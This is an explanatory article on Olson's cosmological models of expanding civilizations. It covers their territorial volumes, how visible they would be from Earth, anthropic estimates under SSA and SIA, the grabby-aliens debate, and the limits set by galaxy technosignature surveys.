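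Two visible rivals can trap a newcomer, so that it meets one of them in every direction before it reaches its maximum radius. If both are 3 Gly away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at any speed above 0.76 of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, the critical speed drops to about 0.29. Olson described his results as best cases because he assumed that the newcomer sees each rival just as that rival starts expanding, and that there are no other rivals it can't yet see.

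### Fighting, sharing and unequal speeds

All these volumes assume that the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it. Sandberg, who made the same assumption, argues that a civilization that can convert matter into energy can threaten to waste its resources before an invader seizes them, leaving the invader with a net loss. This threat would deter an attacker that wants resources, but not one that only wants to eliminate its neighbour.

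Distance also favours the defender. 80,000 Hours' *war in space* explains that an attacker must accelerate a projectile across the space between galaxies, while the defender can push it slightly off course with a beam of energy, using far fewer resources. Beams used for attack would arrive without warning, but the attacker must aim them using old information. To hit a target 2.5 million light years away, the attacker must predict 5 million years of its movement. That may be possible for structures around a star, whose orbit is predictable, but hardly for ones that change course at random.

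The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless predicts, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* on his blog Overcoming Bias, that expanding civilizations will come into direct conflict at their borders. Defence is weakest there because both sides have only just arrived and the distances are short. But fighting there would substantially change the volumes in Olson's model only if one side could keep advancing, and galaxies farther behind the border have had longer to prepare.

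An attacker with better technology might be able to take territory that another civilization already occupies. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) describes a simulation of a single galaxy in which settlers who land on an occupied planet fight its inhabitants. The outcome depends on each side's numbers and technology, so a small but advanced force can win. If all expanding civilizations have reached the limits of technology, as Olson assumed, the first few craft to arrive would face an equally advanced and far more numerous opponent.

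Civilizations could trade or give away territory after the initial division, but this seems a smaller problem for the model. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the final allocation would still depend heavily on the starting one if star systems are easy to defend. Olson's volumes are best understood as that starting allocation.

The results are much more sensitive to the assumption of equal speeds. If the newcomer expands at 0.5 of light speed and a rival 3 Gly away expands at 0.7, the rival goes around the newcomer and closes in behind it. The newcomer then gets about 6 Gly³, instead of the 860 Gly³ it gets when both expand at 0.5.

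A small difference in speed puts the slower civilization at less of a disadvantage. Olson compared civilizations that expand at 0.52 of light speed and take 100 million years to transform a galaxy with others that expand at 0.5 of light speed and take 10 million years. The faster type gains more territory if it starts early, but the slower type does better if it starts late, when neighbours are close and there is little time to benefit from speed.

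Sandberg's work gives some support to the idea that large differences in speed would disappear. More resources allow higher speeds, so if two groups start from the same place, the one with more resources would normally win a race. But a group can also collect resources nearby before setting out for distant targets. In one of his examples, a group that could initially reach only 0.55 of light speed does this and overtakes a rival travelling at 0.83 of light speed over a distance of 200 light years. Eventually dust and radiation limit speed, and extra resources can do little to raise that limit. The resources needed to reach it are small compared with what an expanding civilization controls.

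A slower newcomer would also have time to catch up. In the example with speeds of 0.5 and 0.7, the rival's frontier is still 0.9 Gly away when the newcomer starts and would take about 1.3 billion years to arrive.

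## What would be visible from Earth, and what our own existence implies

An expanding civilization is visible from Earth only if its light has reached us and its spacecraft have not. The faster it expands, the less time there is between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its spacecraft. A civilization that started 1 Gly away and expands at half the speed of light is visible today if it started between about 1 and 1.9 billion years ago. At 0.9 of light speed, the range of possible starting dates is only about 100 million years.

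### The expected number of visible domains

Let X be the comoving distance that light has covered since some past time t. Everything that lay within X of Earth at time t belongs to our past light cone, the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. A civilization that started at time t is visible if its distance from Earth is between vX and X. Any closer, and it would already be here. The volume between those two distances is

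(4π/3)(X³ − v³X³) = (1 − v³)V,

where V is the volume of the whole sphere of radius X. Multiplying by the appearance rate, αF(t), and adding up over all past times gives

expected number visible = α(1 − v³)s.

Here s is F(t)V added up over cosmic history, which comes to about 1,268 Gly³ Gyr. It also appears in the formula for the unfilled fraction of space.

Olson combined the two formulas to remove α. If a share h of the universe is saturated today, the chance that an observer in the remaining space can see at least one domain is 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1), where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. If domains expand at half the speed of light, this chance reaches 50 percent when 9 percent of the universe is saturated. At 0.99 of light speed, it is 13 percent even when 99 percent is saturated.

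### Using our arrival date to limit α

Humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in a galaxy that seems untouched. If α were very high, expanding civilizations would have filled almost all of space before then, and few civilizations like ours could have appeared so late.

Olson turned this into an estimate using the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers. His class is all civilizations that ever reach humanity's stage in unoccupied galaxies. The number reaching it at a given time is proportional to F(t) multiplied by the unfilled fraction of space. With no expanding civilizations, the average date is 14.9 Gyr, with a standard deviation of 5.3 Gyr, so humanity is slightly early. Raising α removes the later civilizations from the class, which makes humanity late by comparison.

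Since α is unknown, Olson worked backwards. He assumed that humanity arrived at the average date, or one or two standard deviations late, and found the α that each assumption requires. He did this for nine expansion speeds and three histories of gamma-ray bursts, which can destroy a planet's ozone layer and set back evolution. That makes 81 scenarios. Without gamma-ray bursts, the expected numbers of visible domains include:

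| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Humanity at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.066 | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

These numbers imply that about 3 percent of the universe is saturated today if humanity arrived at the average date, 37 percent if we are one standard deviation late, and 82 percent if we are two. The expansion speed barely changes these shares, but it greatly affects how much of the saturated space we could see.

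Gamma-ray bursts were more common in the past, and including them in the model raises the expected number of sightings. If civilizations expand at half light speed and humanity appeared at the average date, the number rises from 0.24 to 0.40, or to 0.75 in a deliberately extreme version. If bursts made the early universe hostile, the first civilizations appeared more recently. For our date still to be average, the universe must fill up sooner after our date, which requires a higher α. Olson later called this feature of the method "very counter-intuitive".

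In nearly all the scenarios, an astronomer would have to look beyond 0.25 billion light-years to expect a single sighting. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light and humanity is one standard deviation late, the distance is 2.3 billion light-years. Olson also compared expanding civilizations with those that fill their home galaxy and stop. If both types appear equally often, a survey with limited range is more likely to find an expanding civilization that began outside that range and grew into it than one that stayed in its home galaxy.

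### How large a domain would look

A spherical domain would not look like a sphere from Earth. Light from its far side left earlier, when the domain was smaller, so the near side appears to have expanded farther. Olson derived the exact shape and apparent size. For example, his formula implies that a civilization that began expanding 2 Gly away about 2.7 billion years ago, at half the speed of light, would now appear as a disc about 37 degrees wide, covering 2.6 percent of the sky. Its actual frontier would now be 0.5 Gly from Earth.

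He then calculated typical sizes for 27 scenarios, combining the nine speeds with three ways of setting α. The first places humanity at the average date, the second places it two standard deviations late, and the third uses the α that makes our actual date most probable. In the scenarios where he expected at least one visible domain, the nearest typically covered between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sky. A disc covering 1 percent is about 23 degrees wide, about 45 times the width of the full Moon.

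The total area covered by all domains varies much more. It ranges from 98 percent of the sky, for expansion at a tenth of light speed with humanity two standard deviations late, to 0.016 percent at 0.9 of light speed with humanity at the average date. The general formula is

share of sky covered = 1 − exp(−αv²(1 − v)²s/4).

For a given α, coverage is greatest when domains expand at half the speed of light, because slower domains stay small and faster ones reach the observer soon after they become visible.

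### A simpler upper limit

The SSA method requires guessing how typical our arrival date is, and Olson noted that Milan Ćirković and Amedeo Balbi had criticized this reliance on typicality. The method also requires modeling F(t) into the far future, and the result depends heavily on how habitable planets around small red stars are.

In 2018, Olson proposed a rough upper limit instead. He chose the α for which the unfilled fraction of space is falling as fast as possible today:

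α = 1/(v³s).

At this value, about 63 percent of the universe is already saturated. Humanity is then among the last 7 to 10 percent of civilizations at its stage to appear in an empty galaxy, even if red stars continue to produce life for trillions of years. The number of visible domains simplifies to 1/v³ − 1. For two speeds, the limit gives:

- at half light speed, 7 visible domains covering 12 percent of the sky
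- at 0.9 of light speed, 0.37 visible domains covering 0.3 percent of the sky.

These are close to the highest plausible numbers, and α could be far lower. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light and α is a tenth of the limit, the expected number of visible domains is 0.7. If every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is equally plausible, the chance that α lies within a factor of ten of the limit is about 0.1 percent. Olson got a chance of 3 to 10 percent using a distribution that reflects uncertainty about how many rare conditions intelligence needs. He therefore expected an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", in which a search finds nothing even though civilizations may have saturated much of the universe.

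### The self-indication estimate

Ord asked how the results would change under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict. Olson published the answer in 2020.

He began by treating every power of ten for α as equally plausible, which gives α a probability density proportional to 1/α. Civilizations at humanity's stage appear more often if α is higher, but only in the space that is still empty. The number in our situation is therefore proportional to α exp(−αv³s). Multiplying this by 1/α cancels the α in front and leaves

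P(α) = v³s exp(−αv³s).

The average of this distribution is 1/(v³s), which equals the upper limit from 2018. A value of α that is extreme under SSA is therefore average under SIA.

For any given α, the chance of seeing nothing is exp(−α(1 − v³)s). Averaged over P(α), it becomes v³, so the chance that at least one domain is visible is

1 − v³.

This is 88 percent at half the speed of light and 27 percent at 0.9 times the speed of light. The result does not depend on when planets formed or how long evolution takes, because s and F(t) have dropped out.

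A search that finds nothing lowers the estimate of α. If a perfect survey of the whole sky found no domains, the average α would fall to 1/s, or about 0.0008 per Gly³ per Gyr, whatever the expansion speed. For expansion at half the speed of light, this would be an eightfold reduction.

Even then, life would eventually fill most of the universe if expansion is fast. Olson calculated the expected share that stays empty forever as s/(s + s∞v³), where s∞, about 208,000 Gly³ Gyr, is the equivalent of s for the infinite future. Replacing s∞ with s gives the share still empty today. After a perfect search that finds nothing, the expected saturated shares are:

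| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Saturated today | Saturated in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 99% |

The final shares depend on Olson's model of F(t) in the far future, so they are less secure than the 1 − v³ result.

Olson considered SIA the weakest part of the argument. However wide the initial uncertainty about α, SIA narrows it to about three powers of ten using only the fact that we exist now. He compared this to the "presumptuous philosopher", a thought experiment in which SIA makes a philosopher so sure the universe is full of life that he keeps betting on it as experimental evidence against it mounts.

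### Human survival and travel speed

Olson and Ord applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to two quantities that matter more directly to humanity: q, the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand, and v, the maximum practical speed of expansion. They found that SIA divides the initial probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³. Low values become more likely because they leave more empty space in which civilizations like ours can appear.

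SIA shifts estimates strongly toward lower expansion speeds. Someone who initially thinks that limits of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed are equally likely should become 99.9 percent confident in the lower one. The effect on q is weaker but more worrying. If q is initially equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand, the probability of the lower value rises to 99 percent. If expansion requires both surviving and wanting to expand, SIA lowers the estimated probability of each, so it always raises the estimated risk of extinction.

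If a search finds nothing, the initial probability of each speed v is divided by v³ + c(1 − v³) instead of v³, where c is the share of visible civilizations that the search would have detected. A perfect search cancels the shift towards low speeds, and even one that would detect a tenth of visible civilizations reduces the 99.9 percent in the example to about 88 percent. The estimate of q stays the same, because a lower rate of human-stage civilizations would explain the lack of detections equally well. That estimate returns to its starting value only if humanity begins to expand, which is too late for a useful warning.

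Olson and Ord regarded low speed as a testable prediction. They expected Breakthrough Starshot to meet "frustrating, unforeseen difficulties", and argued that if high speeds proved practical, that would also discredit the pessimism about survival. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, report that the project has since ended. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because a project can end for many reasons unrelated to how fast any civilization could travel.

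### Grabby aliens and Kipping's argument

In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model that became known as "grabby aliens". It has the same geometry as Olson's but a different appearance rate. Hanson's team assumed that intelligence requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps in sequence. As Olson and Ord noted, this multiplies the appearance rate by tⁿ, where n depends on the model. If n is 6, doubling the time available makes intelligence 64 times as likely to appear. Most civilizations should then arise much later than ours, around long-lived stars. Hanson's team explained our early date by proposing that expanding civilizations will take the empty space before those later civilizations can appear.

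Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this "hard steps" account of evolution in 2025, and Kipping, in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, considers the grabby aliens model weaker as a result. If intelligence tends to appear once conditions on a planet allow it, there is no reason to include the factor of tⁿ. The dispute affects Olson's SSA estimates, which depend on the whole history of F(t), but not the 1 − v³ result, because F(t) cancels out there.

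Kipping's anthropic argument was simpler. He pointed out that under SSA, we can infer little about how full the universe is just from living in an empty region, because even an almost full universe has some gaps, and any observers like us must live in them. Olson inferred more from SSA by also using our arrival date.

Kipping found that, under SIA, the number of observers like us is greatest when 63 percent of the universe is filled. This matches Olson's upper limit because both come from maximizing the same expression, α exp(−αv³s). Kipping did not multiply by an initial probability for α, so he found the value that SIA favours most, but not how likely other values are. He also treated the present date as fixed, which he admitted is questionable.

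Kipping then argued that SIA supports the existence of expanding civilizations. Unless something suppresses observers, SIA implies a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the silence we observe. Expanding civilizations would resolve the conflict, though he acknowledged that other mechanisms could too. His model does not require filled regions to look unusual, so an unsuccessful search would be weaker evidence against it than against Olson's.

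### What galaxy surveys have tested

No search has found a galaxy-spanning civilization. Vidal and colleagues reviewed searches for galaxies with missing starlight, excess heat or a complete artificial enclosure, and found no promising candidates. Most of these searches look for Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors that would absorb a star's light and give off the energy as infrared radiation.

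In the newest search of this kind, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found no need for Dyson spheres to explain the light from any of them. When they added artificial signals to the data, their method could detect a civilization using 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy. In a spiral, where warm dust looks similar, the civilization had to use about 20 percent to be detected. They concluded that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

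Larger surveys have been less sensitive. According to Curtis and colleagues, a 2015 search of about 100,000 galaxies could exclude only civilizations that use more than 50 to 80 percent of their galaxy's starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives limits below 3 percent for about 20,000 galaxies. But Curtis and colleagues objected that these limits assume a typical value for starlight instead of measuring each galaxy's, and that the sample leaves out the galaxies where waste heat is hardest to distinguish from natural sources.

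Radio searches have also found nothing. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) covered 1,317 galaxies and could have detected transmitters of around 10²² watts. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio waves with the power of a whole galaxy. This limits Olson's α only if expanding civilizations broadcast on that scale, and his model includes no particular reason for them to do so.

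The percentages also don't apply well to Olson's model, because they are calculated as if each galaxy were an independent test, and in his model saturated galaxies lie together in enormous domains. If one nearby galaxy is untouched, its neighbours probably are too. A sample of 129 nearby galaxies therefore mostly confirms that no domain has reached our surroundings, which the state of the Milky Way already suggested.

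How far a search reaches matters more than how many galaxies it covers. In Olson's model, civilizations hardly appear before the universe is 7.5 Gyr old, so visible ones could have started up to about 8 Gly away. The deepest search that Curtis and colleagues describe, by the astronomer Brian Lacki in 2016, covered about three million galaxies and could detect those like the Milky Way out to 2.3 Gly. A sphere of that radius holds only about 2 percent of the volume within 8 Gly, and Lacki's method works only for galaxies completely enclosed at very low temperatures.

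Olson judged that the 2015 search had probably ruled out the scenarios in which civilizations expand slowly and humanity arrived two standard deviations late. In these scenarios, the nearest visible domain would be only 0.09 Gly away if civilizations expand at a tenth of light speed. Olson and Ord did not settle what share of all visible civilizations existing data would have revealed, so nobody knows how much the lack of detections should change their estimate of expansion speed.

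Olson suggested a better search, using deep observations of many small patches of sky. It would not need to examine every distant galaxy, because a domain would cover so much of the sky. If a domain covered 1 percent of the sky, about 300 randomly chosen patches would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one inside it.
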